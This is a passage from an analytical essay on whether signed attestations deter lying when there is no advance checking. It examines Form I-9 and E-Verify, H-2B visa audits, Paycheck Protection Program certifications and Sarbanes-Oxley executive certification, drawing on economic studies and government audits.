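In March 2026 ICE reclassified several mistakes from technical to substantive. The National Law Review's examples include a missing date of birth in the worker's section and a missing date of hire or job title in the employer's. An employer with one substantive error on each of 100 forms could now face fines of between $28,800 and $286,100, before ICE adjusts them for factors such as good faith and the size of the business.

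The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected to the policy changes in August. Shen (2026), in *Request for Reconsideration of March 2026 Form I-9 Enforcement Policy Changes*, counts 11 reclassified errors and argues that ICE has nearly eliminated the period Congress added in 1996 for employers acting in good faith to correct mistakes. He also complains that ICE made the change in an online fact sheet, without the public consultation that a formal rule requires, and that ICE auditors disagree about whether it took effect in January or March.

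Shen describes the errors as clerical and unrelated to whether the worker may legally work. That is clearly true of a missing job title but less obvious for a missing Alien Registration Number, which an agent would use to look up a green-card holder. But the National Law Review notes that ICE might previously have excused this omission only if the number appeared elsewhere on the form, where an agent could find it.

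The change therefore does little to deter misreporting. An inspector can easily spot a blank box, but a false statement about a good forgery looks the same as a true one. The change gives honest but careless employers more to fear, but not employers who knowingly accept forged cards and fill in every box.

### What E-Verify adds to a signature

E-Verify is a free online system that compares the details on a worker's I-9 with government records. U.S. Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) runs it. After hiring a worker, the employer enters the person's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship status. The system searches Social Security records and, for noncitizens and some naturalized citizens, Department of Homeland Security records. It usually confirms within seconds that the person may work.

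If the details don't match, the worker has a short time to contest the result with the agency concerned, and the employer may not fire the worker in the meantime. If the worker doesn't resolve the mismatch, the system issues a final refusal. According to Jenks, an employer that keeps the worker anyway must notify the Department of Homeland Security, or the law presumes that the employer is knowingly employing an unauthorized worker.

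E-Verify supplies the verification that the I-9 lacks, because the signer does not control the government's records. A forged card with an invented number will fail. A final refusal also helps a prosecutor, because an employer who has received one can hardly claim to have trusted the card. An employer who receives a confirmation has a better defense than the signature alone, because the law protects anyone who relies on the system in good faith from civil and criminal liability.

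A forged card with a real person's name and number can pass E-Verify. FCW's *E-Verify fails to catch half of unauthorized workers, study reveals* (2010) reports an estimate by Westat, a research firm that evaluated the system for the government. Westat estimated that E-Verify wrongly cleared about 54% of the unauthorized workers it checked from September 2007 to June 2008, mainly because of identity fraud. According to Westat's breakdown of all cases, given in the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify*, 3.3% were unauthorized workers who passed, and 0.7% were people with the right to work whom the system flagged at first. These figures imply that about 6.1% of all cases involved unauthorized workers, including about 2.8% who did not pass.

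A later Westat evaluation was more favorable, but it mostly measured errors affecting lawful workers. According to USCIS's *Summary of the Evaluation of the Accuracy of E-Verify Findings*, the share of lawful workers initially flagged had fallen to 0.3% by 2010, and about 94% of the final refusals in fiscal year 2009 were correct. The other 6% of that year's roughly 191,000 refusals comes to more than 10,000 people with the right to work. The summary gives no new figure for unauthorized workers who passed.

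The 54% figure is therefore old, and the true share may have fallen since. Employers can now compare the photographs on passports, green cards and work permits with the government's copies, and E-Verify checks driver's licenses against the records of 44 states and other jurisdictions. But Hahn notes that the Department of Homeland Security has conceded that the system can't always match the photograph on a state license. She also says that no current, externally reviewed error rate is available. E-Verify instantly confirmed 98% of the 43.5 million people whom employers checked in fiscal year 2024, but that figure doesn't measure the error rate, because it includes everyone who passed under a borrowed identity.

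GAO, Congress's audit agency, has found that E-Verify remains vulnerable to identity theft and to fraud by employers. An employer who wants to keep a worker can enter somebody else's details or skip the check.

### Who uses it

Federal law leaves E-Verify voluntary for most private employers. Jenks puts the number enrolled at 1,392,898 in late 2025, which is about one in six of the 8.3 million American businesses with employees in 2022. Large employers are much more likely to enroll, so the system covers a bigger share of hiring than of businesses. If hiring in fiscal year 2024 was close to the 64.5 million hires reported for a later period, employers ran about two checks for every three hires.

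Most federal contractors must use E-Verify, but officials have often not checked whether they do. Hahn cites a 2023 GAO report on about 74,000 contract awards from fiscal year 2021, only about 15% of which had a contractor recorded as using E-Verify. In November 2026 the government began comparing its records. Betz and Mizell (2026), in *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown*, report that the government flagged 1,579 contractors, with more than $53 billion in contracts, over possible gaps and set a deadline of December 16. Some of these gaps may be errors in the records. Officials can check whether a contractor has enrolled without visiting a workplace, but they can't check the truth of an I-9 that way.

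More than 20 states require some or all employers to use E-Verify. The Legal Arizona Workers Act, which took effect in January 2008, covers every employer in the state. The state can suspend the business license of a firm that knowingly hires an unauthorized worker, and can revoke it for a second offense. For many firms, losing a license is a much more serious threat than the federal fines.

Georgia added a second sworn statement, an affidavit that a private firm with more than ten employees must give its city or county before it can obtain or renew a business license. The affidavit states that the firm uses E-Verify, and knowingly swearing a false one is a crime under state law. Because the affidavit includes the firm's E-Verify number, an official can easily check whether the firm has enrolled, but it is harder to tell whether the firm checks everyone it hires.

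### Did the checks reduce unauthorized employment?

Every American employer has had to sign the I-9 since the 1980s, so researchers cannot compare states with and without it. According to estimates in *Employment Effects of State Legislation against the Hiring of Unauthorized Immigrant Workers* (Bohn and Lofstrom, 2012), the unauthorized population grew from about 3 million in the late 1980s to around 11 million in 2009. It might have grown faster without the form, but the signature did not close the job market to unauthorized workers. Bohn and Lofstrom also note that the government did little to enforce the 1986 sanctions.

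The state laws are easier to study because some states adopted them and others did not. Employers already had to sign a statement, so comparing the states can show the effect of adding data matching and, in Arizona, the threat of losing a business license.

Bohn, Lofstrom and Raphael (2014), in *Did the 2007 Legal Arizona Workers Act Reduce the State's Unauthorized Immigrant Population?*, used a method called synthetic control. They compared Arizona with a weighted average of other states, choosing the weights to match Arizona's population before the law, and treated any later gap as the law's effect. They focused on Hispanic noncitizens because surveys don't record who is unauthorized. This group shrank by about 92,000 people, or 17%. In a 2011 version of the study, Bohn and colleagues reported no similar fall among naturalized Hispanic citizens, whom the law did not target. This makes it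 less likely that the recession or general hostility to Hispanic people explains the whole result.

Bohn and Lofstrom used the same method to study the jobs of those who stayed. Among noncitizen Hispanic men with at most a high school education, the share in wage or salary jobs fell by 11.4 percentage points relative to the synthetic Arizona. They ran the same test on each of the other states, none of which had such a law, and found no fall as large. They estimate that the law removed about 56,000 noncitizen Hispanic workers from wage and salary jobs.

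By April 2010, more than two years after the law took effect, Arizona officials had brought only three prosecutions, all in one county. Bohn and Lofstrom say this may reflect good compliance or a lack of money for investigations. But employers in the state ran only about half of their new hires through E-Verify in the year to September 2009, so compliance can't have been very good. The threat of losing a license may still have frightened many firms, and checks by the firms that did comply would have excluded some workers without any prosecution.

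### Large firms complied and small ones mostly did not

Ayromloo, Feigenberg and Lubotsky (2020), in *States Taking the Reins*, measured how many employers obeyed the laws across the states that passed them. They used a freedom of information request to get counts of E-Verify checks by county, industry and firm size from 2004 to 2016, and compared these with the number of hires. They compared counties before and after their state passed a law with counties in states that had not passed one.

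State laws requiring these checks raised the share of hires that employers checked by only 16.4 percentage points. In the first full year after a law passed, the share rose by 23 points at firms with 20 or more employees and by three points at smaller ones. Most of the laws eventually covered small firms too, so exemptions explain little of the difference. The measured share probably understates compliance somewhat, because the hiring data count people who return to a former employer after a few months away. Even so, many small firms evidently ignored the requirement, although the checks took time but carried no fee.

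Ayromloo and colleagues found that Hispanic employment fell by 8.7% after a law passed, and that employment fell by 19% among people they classed as probably undocumented. Nearly all of the lost Hispanic jobs were in larger firms. Within a state, workers moved from larger firms to smaller ones, and from counties where more employers complied to counties where fewer did. Some of the jobs that larger firms lost had therefore only moved to firms that didn't check. The study grouped Georgia with the other states, so its results can't show whether Georgia's affidavits led more firms to comply.

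Economists disagree about some of these effects. Orrenius, Zavodny and Gutierrez, in *Do State Employment Eligibility Verification Laws Affect Job Turnover?*, also found that the laws reduced Hispanic employment, but they found little change in how often people started or left jobs. Ayromloo and colleagues found that both hires and departures fell by more than 13% among Hispanic workers. They suggest that workers who could not pass a check stayed in their jobs because the laws applied only to new hires. They attribute most of the disagreement to earlier studies' statistical choice to allow each place its own steady trend over time. If a law's effect grows year by year, this method counts some of the effect as part of the trend. Their argument is reasonable for outcomes that were not already diverging between places with and without the laws before the laws began, and their graphs of Hispanic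 employment support it.

The effect on population is less certain than the effect on jobs. Ayromloo and colleagues found no fall in the number of probably undocumented people after a law passed. When they counted from the date of enforcement instead, they could reproduce the fall that others had reported, but the number had risen just after the laws passed, which made the later drop look larger. Arizona may also be a special case, since it adopted several other laws aimed at immigrants in the same period.

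### Contractors and lower pay

Arizona's law does not treat independent contractors as employees, and federal law doesn't require a firm to complete an I-9 for them. A firm can therefore ask a worker to continue the same job as a contractor, without anyone at the firm having to sign anything about the worker's documents. Knowingly using an unauthorized contractor is still illegal, but a prosecutor has no sworn form to start from.

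This seems to have happened on a large scale. Bohn and Lofstrom found that self-employment among less-educated noncitizen Hispanic men in Arizona roughly doubled, rising by 8.3 percentage points more than in the synthetic Arizona. That is about 25,000 more self-employed people, compared with the estimated 56,000 who lost wage and salary jobs. The survey data don't show how many of them still worked for their former employers and how many had become day laborers or street vendors, for example. Hahn told Congress that E-Verify laws are also associated with more subcontracting. A large firm can hire a smaller one to supply the crew, and the smaller firm, which is less likely to use E-Verify, then signs the I-9s.

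Workers who keep their jobs may earn less. Orrenius and Zavodny (2014), in *How Do E-Verify Mandates Affect Unauthorized Immigrant Workers?*, found that the state laws lowered the average hourly earnings of Mexican men who were probably unauthorized. More likely unauthorized Mexican women went to work, perhaps to make up for the lost income. One explanation for the lower pay is that employers deduct the expected fine from wages. If an employer sees a one-in-twenty chance each year of a $5,724 fine, the expected cost is $286, which the employer can recover by paying a full-time worker about 14 cents an hour less. Another explanation is that workers who can't easily change jobs have less bargaining power.

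Both explanations also apply to the 1986 law. Congress imposed the checks on most employers in 1987 but on farms only at the end of 1988, so the economists Cynthia Bansak and Steven Raphael compared Latino workers in the two groups. They found that in the southwestern states, the hourly pay of Latino workers outside farming fell relative to that of Latino farmworkers, after adjusting for changes in white workers' pay. They couldn't tell which workers were unauthorized, so some of the people who lost income may have been authorized to work.

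### Costs to people with the right to work

Employers who can't tell which applicants are unauthorized may avoid everyone who seems likely to be. In 1990 GAO estimated from a survey that about 10% of employers had begun to discriminate by national origin because of the 1986 law, for example by turning away applicants with a foreign appearance or accent. The estimate relies on employers' own answers, so some may have concealed such practices, and others may have blamed the law for something they would have done anyway.

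E-Verify could reduce this kind of discrimination by giving employers a better test than a person's accent. Bohn and Lofstrom explain how it could also increase discrimination. Employers run the check only after hiring a worker and can't fire anyone who is contesting a mismatch, so an employer who expects trouble with a foreign-born worker's records can avoid it by hiring somebody else. In Westat data for the spring of 2008, the system initially flagged mismatches for 3.2% of naturalized citizens, against 0.1% of native-born citizens.

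Studies of employment have found different results. Bohn and Lofstrom found no significant change in wage and salary work among less-educated naturalized or native-born Hispanics in Arizona. Across several states, Ayromloo and colleagues found that employment fell by 13.2% among Hispanics who probably had the right to work. Discrimination could explain that drop, but so could misclassification. Ayromloo and colleagues classed people as probably undocumented if they were foreign-born, were not veterans and had no education beyond high school, so an unauthorized worker with a year of college would count as documented.

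The evidence is mixed on whether lawful workers get the jobs that unauthorized workers lose, as supporters of the laws hope. Orrenius and Zavodny found that the laws improved employment and earnings among male Mexican immigrants who had become citizens, as RealClearPolicy's *The Impact of E-Verify* (2014) also reports. Ayromloo and colleagues found no gain for native-born workers as a whole, and found that employment fell 2.7% among those with a high school education or less. Some of them may have worked in firms that shrank when unauthorized colleagues left.

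### Would checking everyone work better?

Jenks argues that E-Verify will deter illegal immigration properly only when every employer has to use it. She quotes a 2016 paper in which Orrenius and Zavodny found that the state laws reduced the number of unauthorized immigrants and diverted some new arrivals to other states. A national law would leave no state without the requirement. She adds that a sign saying a firm uses E-Verify deters many unauthorized workers from applying. Westat's error rate would not include these workers.

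Hahn thinks a national law would drive more people into cash jobs with few protections. She cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that a 2013 bill for a national requirement would have cut Social Security payroll tax revenue by $88 billion, because employers would have paid more workers off the books. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the system could shut hundreds of thousands of Americans out of jobs, at least in the short run.

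A national law would end the diversion between states, as Jenks says. It wouldn't by itself stop workers from moving to small firms, becoming contractors or borrowing identities. Small firms barely responded to the state laws, and a federal law would probably change that only if somebody inspected them. A national law would also make a usable identity more valuable, because a worker without one would have fewer places to work.

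### Prosecuting the owners

Employers who run every required check can still lose their workers. In 2025, immigration agents raided Glenn Valley Foods, an Omaha meat plant that had used E-Verify for years, and detained 70 to 80 people, nearly half the workforce. Hahn says such cases show E-Verify is no safe harbor, while Jenks says the law provides one. They are talking about different risks. The law protects employers who relied on the system in good faith from liability, but it doesn't let them keep the workers.

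Owners who never tried to comply face much more serious charges. In November 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged the president and the treasurer of Orduna Plumbing with conspiracy and with transporting and harboring unauthorized immigrants for profit. *From Worksite To Wire Fraud* (Lurie, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege the company employed more than 250 people between 2022 and 2024, only six of whom had the right to work, and took in about $74 million. Lurie does not mention a charge of signing a false I-9.

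Prosecutors had good reasons to choose these charges. Harboring for profit carries up to ten years in prison, twice the maximum for a false attestation. It also covers reckless disregard of a worker's status, so an owner who ignored obvious signs can be guilty without having known for certain. To convict the same owner of false attestation, prosecutors would have to prove that the owner signed the form, or had somebody else sign it, knowing it was false. They could not bring that charge against a firm that never filled in the forms.

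This one case can't show how often prosecutors rely on false attestations, but it fits the approach ICE described in a 2008 policy document. ICE called criminal prosecutions, asset seizures and substantial civil fines the most effective deterrent, and said its agents would look for crimes such as smuggling, identity theft and money laundering, usually by owners and senior managers. The claim about deterrence was the agency's opinion, not a measured result. Still, the approach suggests that a dishonest owner has most to fear from an investigation of the whole business, in which payroll records and workers' testimony may matter more than the signed attestation.

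## When a signed promise replaces advance checking: guest-worker permits and pandemic loans

Employers get nothing from the government for signing Form I-9, but in two other American programs the signer receives permission to bring in foreign workers or a loan that the borrower may never have to repay. The officials running these programs had more applications than they could check in time, so they accepted signed statements first and planned to check some later.

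### A bet on deterrence in the H-2B program

An H-2B visa lets a foreigner do a temporary job outside farming, most often in landscaping. The Labor Department must first confirm that no qualified American is available and that hiring foreigners won't worsen pay or conditions for Americans in similar jobs. Congress limits the visas to 66,000 in a normal year. They usually run out within weeks, so a slow decision can leave an employer without these workers for the season.

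Until 2009, a state agency compared the offered wage with local pay and supervised the employer's search for American workers. A federal office then reviewed the file again. The Department of Labor replaced this system with a rule published in December 2008, explaining that applications had risen by 129% since fiscal year 2000, that its funding had not kept pace, and that it had no authority to charge employers a fee.

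Under the new rule, employers recruited without supervision, attested that they had met the program's conditions, and kept their evidence for three years in case an official asked for it. The department still set the minimum wage for each job and checked that the employer was a real business, but it could approve an application without seeing the evidence. The rule also let the department, for the first time, audit H-2B employers, fine them, and ban them from the program (debarment). Knowingly lying on the application was already a crime under § 1001.

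The department therefore removed most advance checks and raised the expected penalty at the same time. If penalties and later audits deter well, employers should have kept their promises about as often as before.

### The Labor Department's case for ending it

Two years later, the Department of Labor concluded that many employers were not keeping their signed promises. Its 2011 proposal to restore advance review, *Temporary Non-Agricultural Employment of H-2B Aliens in the United States*, reported two rounds of audits. In the first, 52% of audited employers who had attested to compliance were not complying. Compliance was higher in the second round, and 55% of audited cases across both rounds complied.

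In serious cases, employers had paid less than the required wage, exaggerated the hours or the number of workers they needed, or turned Americans away on pretexts, such as lacking a commercial driver's license for a job that involved no such driving. Many employers did not reply to the auditors, and some letters came back undelivered, which suggested that the company did not exist.

Employers' groups and others objected that the Department of Labor had not disclosed how many cases it audited and seemed to count trivial violations the same as grave ones. The department replied in *Temporary Non-Agricultural Employment of H-2B Aliens in the United States* (2012) that the audits showed a pattern of noncompliance, whatever its degree, but it still did not give the number of cases. It also described both rounds of audits as random samples, although its 2011 proposal had called the first "primarily"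 random and had not said how officials chose the second.

The department's better argument did not depend on employers being dishonest. If employers had sent in their evidence beforehand, officials would have noticed faults in many of the audited applications and could have asked for corrections before any foreign worker arrived or any American lost a job. An audit finds the same faults after the season, when a warning or a penalty does little for the American who didn't get the job.

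However, the department never showed that employers had behaved better under the old system. The 55% figure shows that many attestations were unreliable, but without a compliance rate from before 2009, it does not show that attestation made employers less compliant.

Lawsuits kept the 2012 rule from taking effect. According to the Department of Homeland Security, a court struck down nearly all of the Labor Department's H-2B rules in March 2015. The next month, the two departments jointly issued *Temporary Non-Agricultural Employment of H-2B Aliens in the United States* (2015), which brought back advance review.

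### Did compliance fall from 55% to 35%?

The Cato Institute compared the department's 55% figure with data in GAO's *H-2B Visas* (2020) and found that only 35% of audited employers had complied fully in 2018. It concluded that the return to advance review had failed and that the program's complexity makes small violations inevitable.

The 2018 figures are accurate. GAO counted 503 audits that the department completed in that fiscal year:

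| Outcome | Audits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 175 | 35% |
| Warning letter | 307 | 61% |
| Supervised recruitment in future | 14 | 3% |
| Debarment | 3 | 1% |
| No finding | 4 | 1% |

The first two rows add up to the 96% of employers who, in Cato's reading, complied or committed only minor violations. The comparison with 2010 is much weaker.

A change in how officials chose employers to audit probably doesn't explain the fall. Officials told GAO that they chose employers mostly at random in 2018, apart from some with earlier violations. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Overview of Vulnerabilities and Challenges in Foreign Labor Certification Programs* (2020) reports that 99% were chosen at random from October 2014 to February 2019. The earlier audits seem to have been largely random too, although outsiders can't tell how large the sample was.

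But the 2015 rule also lengthened the period in which employers had to recruit and hire Americans, and required them to rehire recent former employees who were available, according to the Department of Labor. An employer with more duties has more chances to miss one. Suppose that employers meet each duty 97% of the time, independently of the others. With 20 duties, 54% of employers would meet all of them. With 34 duties, only about 36% would, even though they were just as careful about each one.

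Enforcement had changed as well. Congress barred the department from auditing H-2B employers from December 2015 to May 2017, and audits didn't resume until September 2017. Employers had therefore worked under the new rule for more than two years without a single audit under it. Some may have misunderstood their duties, and others may have noticed that nobody was checking. The second possibility would be a failure of deterrence, nearly the opposite of Cato's explanation.

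The 2015 system reviewed applications in advance, but it also relied on signatures. Employers had to submit the job offer and a report listing each American applicant and the reason for any rejection. They also attested to 26 conditions, and the Inspector General found that officials approved applications without documents to support those attestations. Many of the conditions concern what happens after approval, such as workers' pay. Several of the warning letters GAO read were for failing to report that a worker had left early, which officials could not have checked in advance.

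From 2016, Congress barred the department from spending money to enforce two of the 26 promises, though employers still had to make them. One guaranteed three-quarters of the advertised hours, and the other gave Americans in matching jobs the same terms as the foreign workers.

### What counts as a minor violation

Cato's 96% figure is based on treating every violation that led to a warning letter as minor. It therefore depends on how the department responded, which in turn depends on what its auditors looked at. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Management of H-2B Program Needs to Be Strengthened* (2012) describes a closer check of 33 employers, 31 of whom the Inspector General's staff visited. Twenty-seven of the 33 could not support attestations they had made. The department's own auditors had not been asking for the necessary source documents, and they did most of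 their audits six months after the jobs had ended.

An employer who cannot support a statement hasn't necessarily lied, and the 33 may not have been typical. But the result makes it hard to treat a warning letter as proof that nothing serious happened. The three debarments in 2018 also provide little evidence about lying, because the debarment letters that GAO read were issued to employers who had failed to send documents to the auditors.

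The 2010 audit results have no breakdown by severity. Serious violations could have become rarer and minor ones more common without changing either headline percentage. The two percentages therefore cannot establish whether advance review works better than attestation.

The program for permanent work visas gives a clearer idea of what documents add. Employers attest there too, but in fiscal year 2019 officials asked for evidence on 16% of applications before deciding. They refused 21% of those, compared with 3% of the applications they decided from the form alone. Officials picked some of the 16% by set criteria, so these may have been weaker applications. The closer review also took seven months on average, which would be too slow for seasonal employers such as landscapers.

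### Audits too rare or too shallow to frighten anyone

Audits after the fact deter lying only if employers expect them and they can expose a lie. The table below gives figures for H-2B and for H-2A, the equivalent program for farm workers, where employers attest to 17 conditions. The first two rows come from the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *DOL Needs to Improve Debarment Processes* (2020) and the third from its *ETA Can Improve Its Management of the H-2A Program* (2025).

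| Program and period | Approved applications | Audits | Share audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-2B, fiscal years 2015 to 2018 | 27,425 | 1,354 | 4.9% |
| H-2A, fiscal years 2015 to 2018 | 39,375 | 3,140 | 8% |
| H-2A, January 2022 to March 2023 | 29,203 | 33 | 0.1% |

The H-2B audits led to 22 debarments, or one for about every 1,250 approved applications. If debarment would cost a landscaping firm $1 million, the average expected loss from debarment is about $800 per application. A firm that broke the rules badly would face an above-average risk, and separate investigators could also catch it. Still, underpaying a crew for one season could easily save more than $800.

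The 2025 findings, which concern only farm workers, show that even an audited employer may face few consequences. The Inspector General re-examined six audits, and in five the employers had not supplied enough evidence to show that workers had received their pay and travel money. One employer reported identical travel and lodging costs for all 17 of its workers, although they had started on different dates. The department sent two of the employers letters closing the audit without further action. But the Inspector General also reviewed 45 approved applications and found that most met the rules on recruitment, wages and housing.

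Better targeting would help a small number of audits find more violations. Officials found violations in 67% of the H-2A applications they chose because of information they had received, compared with roughly 21% of those they picked at random. The department has selected H-2B employers by risk since September 2022, and GAO reports 144 completed audits under the new method. The violation rate in these audits can't be compared with the 35% or 55%, because officials are now looking for likely violators.

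Officials have the least power to check H-1B employers, who hire foreigners for specialized jobs such as programming. Most of these employers attest to four conditions, covering pay, working conditions, labor disputes and notice to existing staff. The Labor Department must approve an application within seven working days unless it is incomplete or obviously inaccurate, and the law largely limits investigators to acting on complaints. About 95% of investigations start with a complaint from an aggrieved party, usually a worker who has already left the employer. Current workers rarely complain, because they may have to leave the country if their employer is barred from the program.

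The Inspector General reported that investigators completed 825 H-1B cases from fiscal year 2015 to 2018 and found violations in 649, but only 38 ended in debarment. For the most common violation, underpayment, investigators had to prove that the employer acted knowingly or recklessly. The labor secretary could order an investigation without a complaint, but by 2020 no secretary had done so.

### A loan for anyone who certified a need

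The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) relied on signatures to lend a much larger sum. Congress created it in March 2020 to help small businesses keep paying their staff during the pandemic. Banks made the loans and the Small Business Administration (SBA) guaranteed them. A business could borrow two and a half times its monthly payroll, up to $10 million, at 1% interest, and owed nothing if it spent the money on wages and other approved costs. By August 2020 the program had lent $525 billion to 5.21 million borrowers.

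Applicants certified that economic uncertainty "makes the loan necessary to support ongoing operations". The form carried a warning that a knowingly false statement could bring up to five years in prison under § 1001, and up to 30 years under § 1014 if made to a federally insured lender. But "necessary" had no definition. In the first weeks of the pandemic, almost any business could sincerely believe it needed the money, so a lie about need would have been very hard to prove.

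The first $349 billion ran out within about two weeks, and newspapers reported that some of it had gone to publicly traded companies. On April 23 the SBA and the Treasury issued guidance that borrowers must consider whether they could get money elsewhere without significantly harming the business. They added that a publicly traded company with substantial market value and access to capital markets was unlikely to be able to certify its need in good faith. Days later the government announced that it would review every loan above $2 million.

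The government also offered a safe harbor: it would treat borrowers who repaid by May 7, a deadline later moved to May 18, as having certified in good faith. In the terms of Kaplow and Shavell's model, the only penalty for self-reporting was now the loss of the loan, and borrowers did not even have to admit wrongdoing.

### Listed companies gave the money back

Balyuk, Prabhala and Puri (2020), in *Indirect Costs of Government Aid and Intermediary Supply Effects*, used company filings to study about 553 listed firms that took PPP loans. Over 100 firms returned the money without using it. Their share prices rose by about 3% when they announced this, which more than made up for the subsidy they lost by giving up an exceptionally cheap loan. For a company worth $50 million, a 3% rise is a gain of $1.5 million.

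Balyuk and colleagues consider two innocent explanations, that the firms disliked the conditions for loan forgiveness or that they found money elsewhere. Neither seems sufficient, since a firm that ignored the conditions would still have had a loan at 1%, which few lenders could match. Balyuk and colleagues conclude that firms wanted to escape government scrutiny and that investors were glad when they did. An investigation can last years, occupy senior managers and make it harder to raise money, even if it ends without a penalty.

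Investors may also have welcomed a repayment because it showed that the firm could manage without a cheap loan in a crisis. That alone might have raised the share price, so the price change can't show how much of the gain came from avoiding an investigation.

It is also doubtful that the repayments mainly corrected false claims. Many firms had signed before the April guidance existed, and those that sincerely thought in early April that they needed the loan had not lied. Most firms in the sample were also very small for publicly traded companies, and such firms often have trouble raising money, so some of those that repaid were probably the kind of business Congress meant to help.

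Some firms that repaid their pandemic loans had plenty of cash or could easily have sold shares, and for them the threat worked as intended. Others may have repaid loans they were entitled to keep. The guidance did not say how much market value was substantial or how much harm was significant, so a cautious finance director with a good case for keeping the loan had almost as much reason to repay as one with a bad case. Economists call it over-deterrence when a vague rule with a frightening penalty also discourages lawful conduct. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to know how much each firm could have borrowed elsewhere, and on what terms.

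The SBA eventually asked borrowers of $2 million or more for facts, using a questionnaire described in Crowell & Moring's *The Anticipated SBA Evaluation of PPP Borrower's Economic Necessity Certification* (2020). The questions included whether the borrower had paid dividends and whether it employed anyone earning over $250,000 a year. Borrowers had ten business days to reply and had to certify that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believed their answers were correct. These answers were far easier to disprove than a claim of necessity, but the SBA would still judge necessity on all the circumstances. The agency dropped the questionnaire in July 2021.

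### Small borrowers whom nobody was watching

In May 2020 the SBA announced that it would treat every borrower of less than $2 million as having certified its need for the loan in good faith. These borrowers could still go to prison for inventing a business or a payroll, but they had no reason to expect an automatic review.

The economists John Griffin, Samuel Kruger and Prateek Mahajan searched the loan records for signs of such inventions: businesses missing from official registers, several businesses at one home address, implausibly high pay per employee, and job numbers that conflicted with what the same business had told another relief program. In an August 2021 draft, they found at least one of these signs in about 1.8 million of the program's 11.8 million loans, worth $76 billion. The average suspicious loan was about $42,000, far below the level that triggered a review. Online lenders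 had made a disproportionate share of the suspicious loans.

The SBA's Inspector General estimated in 2023 that $64 billion of PPP lending was potentially fraudulent. The SBA disputed the methods and put likely fraud at $36 billion across all its pandemic programs. Some suspicious records may belong to honest borrowers, since a real sole trader may be missing from a register. But even the SBA's figure implies that applicants made a very large number of false statements on forms that listed prison as a penalty for lying.

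Prosecutors brought charges over only a small fraction of the suspicious PPP loans. By April 2024 the Justice Department had charged more than 3,500 people with fraud against pandemic programs of all kinds. Even if each case had involved a different suspicious PPP loan, that would be about one in 500 of those loans. The number will have grown since, because in 2022 Congress extended the time limit for prosecuting PPP fraud to ten years, but someone filling in the form in 2020 could not have known the limit would be extended.

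Large and small borrowers saw essentially the same criminal warning, but many listed companies returned money they might have been entitled to, while a great many small borrowers apparently took money they weren't entitled to. One obvious difference is that large borrowers were more likely to be reviewed. This suggests that the warning deterred people mainly when they expected someone to check their answers.

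The comparison is rough because the two groups differed in other ways. Unlike a person who invents a company, a listed company has a reputation, assets and a public record of its borrowing. Its doubtful statement was also an opinion about need rather than a lie about a plain fact. A fairer test would compare similar businesses that had borrowed just above and just below $2 million before the government announced that threshold. If those just above it repaid much more often, the expected review would be the likely reason.

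The government could have caught the most common lies without reviewing every small loan, which would have taken years. It already held payroll tax records for genuine employers, and a computer could have compared them with the applications before the banks paid out, much as E-Verify compares new hires' details with government records. This comparison could not have tested whether a loan was necessary.

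## Chief executives' certification of company accounts

The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company must certify every quarterly and annual report, whereas pandemic borrowers signed only once, to get a loan. Congress required this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies. They also face far more checking than a landscaper or a small borrower, because outside auditors examine the annual accounts, and investors, journalists and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) read them.

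### One civil certification and one criminal

Section 302 of the Act requires the two officers to certify that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also vouch for the company's internal controls, the procedures for keeping errors and fraud out of the figures. For example, a company may bar the employee who approves a payment from also recording it. The SEC enforces section 302 in civil cases.

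Section 906 adds a shorter statement with its own criminal penalty. The officers certify that the report "fully complies" with the reporting rules of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and fairly presents the company's condition "in all material respects". An officer who signs knowing that this is untrue faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximum rises to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is willful, but the statute doesn't define the difference between willful and knowing.

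An article in the Business Crimes Bulletin (2002) pointed out that the words "in all material respects" apply only to the company's financial condition. In theory, an officer could therefore commit a crime by certifying full compliance while knowing of a trivial technical breach. The article said that courts probably would not accept this reading, given the heavy penalties.

### What was already illegal

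An executive who lied in a company's accounts in 2001 could already go to prison. Section 10(b) of the 1934 Act prohibits fraud in connection with buying and selling shares, and another section makes it a crime to file a willfully false report. The general false-statement law, § 1001, also applied. In 2002, Congress doubled the maximum prison term for willful violations of the 1934 Act from 10 years to 20, so an executive who commits a fraud and then certifies the false accounts faces the same 20-year maximum for either offense.

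In the signer's calculation, p × q × S, the signature should mostly raise q, the chance of proving that the signer knew of a fraud. A chief executive who has certified reviewing the accounts and evaluating the controls can't easily claim to have left that work to the accountants. The signature doesn't make fraud more likely to be detected (p), and it adds little to the personal sanction (S).

A conviction under section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires proof that the officer knew of the falsehood. A law-journal comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, argued for criminalizing recklessness too, so that ignoring an obvious risk would be enough for a conviction.

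### The order to swear by August 14

On June 27, 2002, before Congress acted, the SEC ordered the top two officers of 947 companies with revenues above $1.2 billion to swear that their recent reports were accurate or to state under oath why they could not. Most had until August 14. The order gave officers an official way to admit that something was wrong, which Form I-9 does not give an employer who knows that a new hire is unauthorized.

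Griffin and Lont (2003) counted 695 companies whose officers had to swear to their accounts by the SEC's deadline of August 14, 2002. Of these, 631 met the deadline, and many of the other 64 had received extensions. Some officers swore hastily or in the wrong form, and by the end of the next day only 334 certifications met the SEC's requirements. Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, reports that most of the companies that failed to certify were already well known to be in financial trouble or to have unreliable accounts. The SEC's order did not produce the wave of corrected accounts that some people had expected.

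Economists treated the order as a natural experiment, an event outside the companies' control whose effects they could measure. They mostly looked at share prices. The usual method is to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and to call any difference from that estimate on the day of the event an abnormal return.

Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 of the companies. They found no significant abnormal return when companies certified, and none on August 15 for companies that had not certified. Trading volume and price swings didn't change significantly either. Florida State University (2007) quoted Haslem's explanation that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad".

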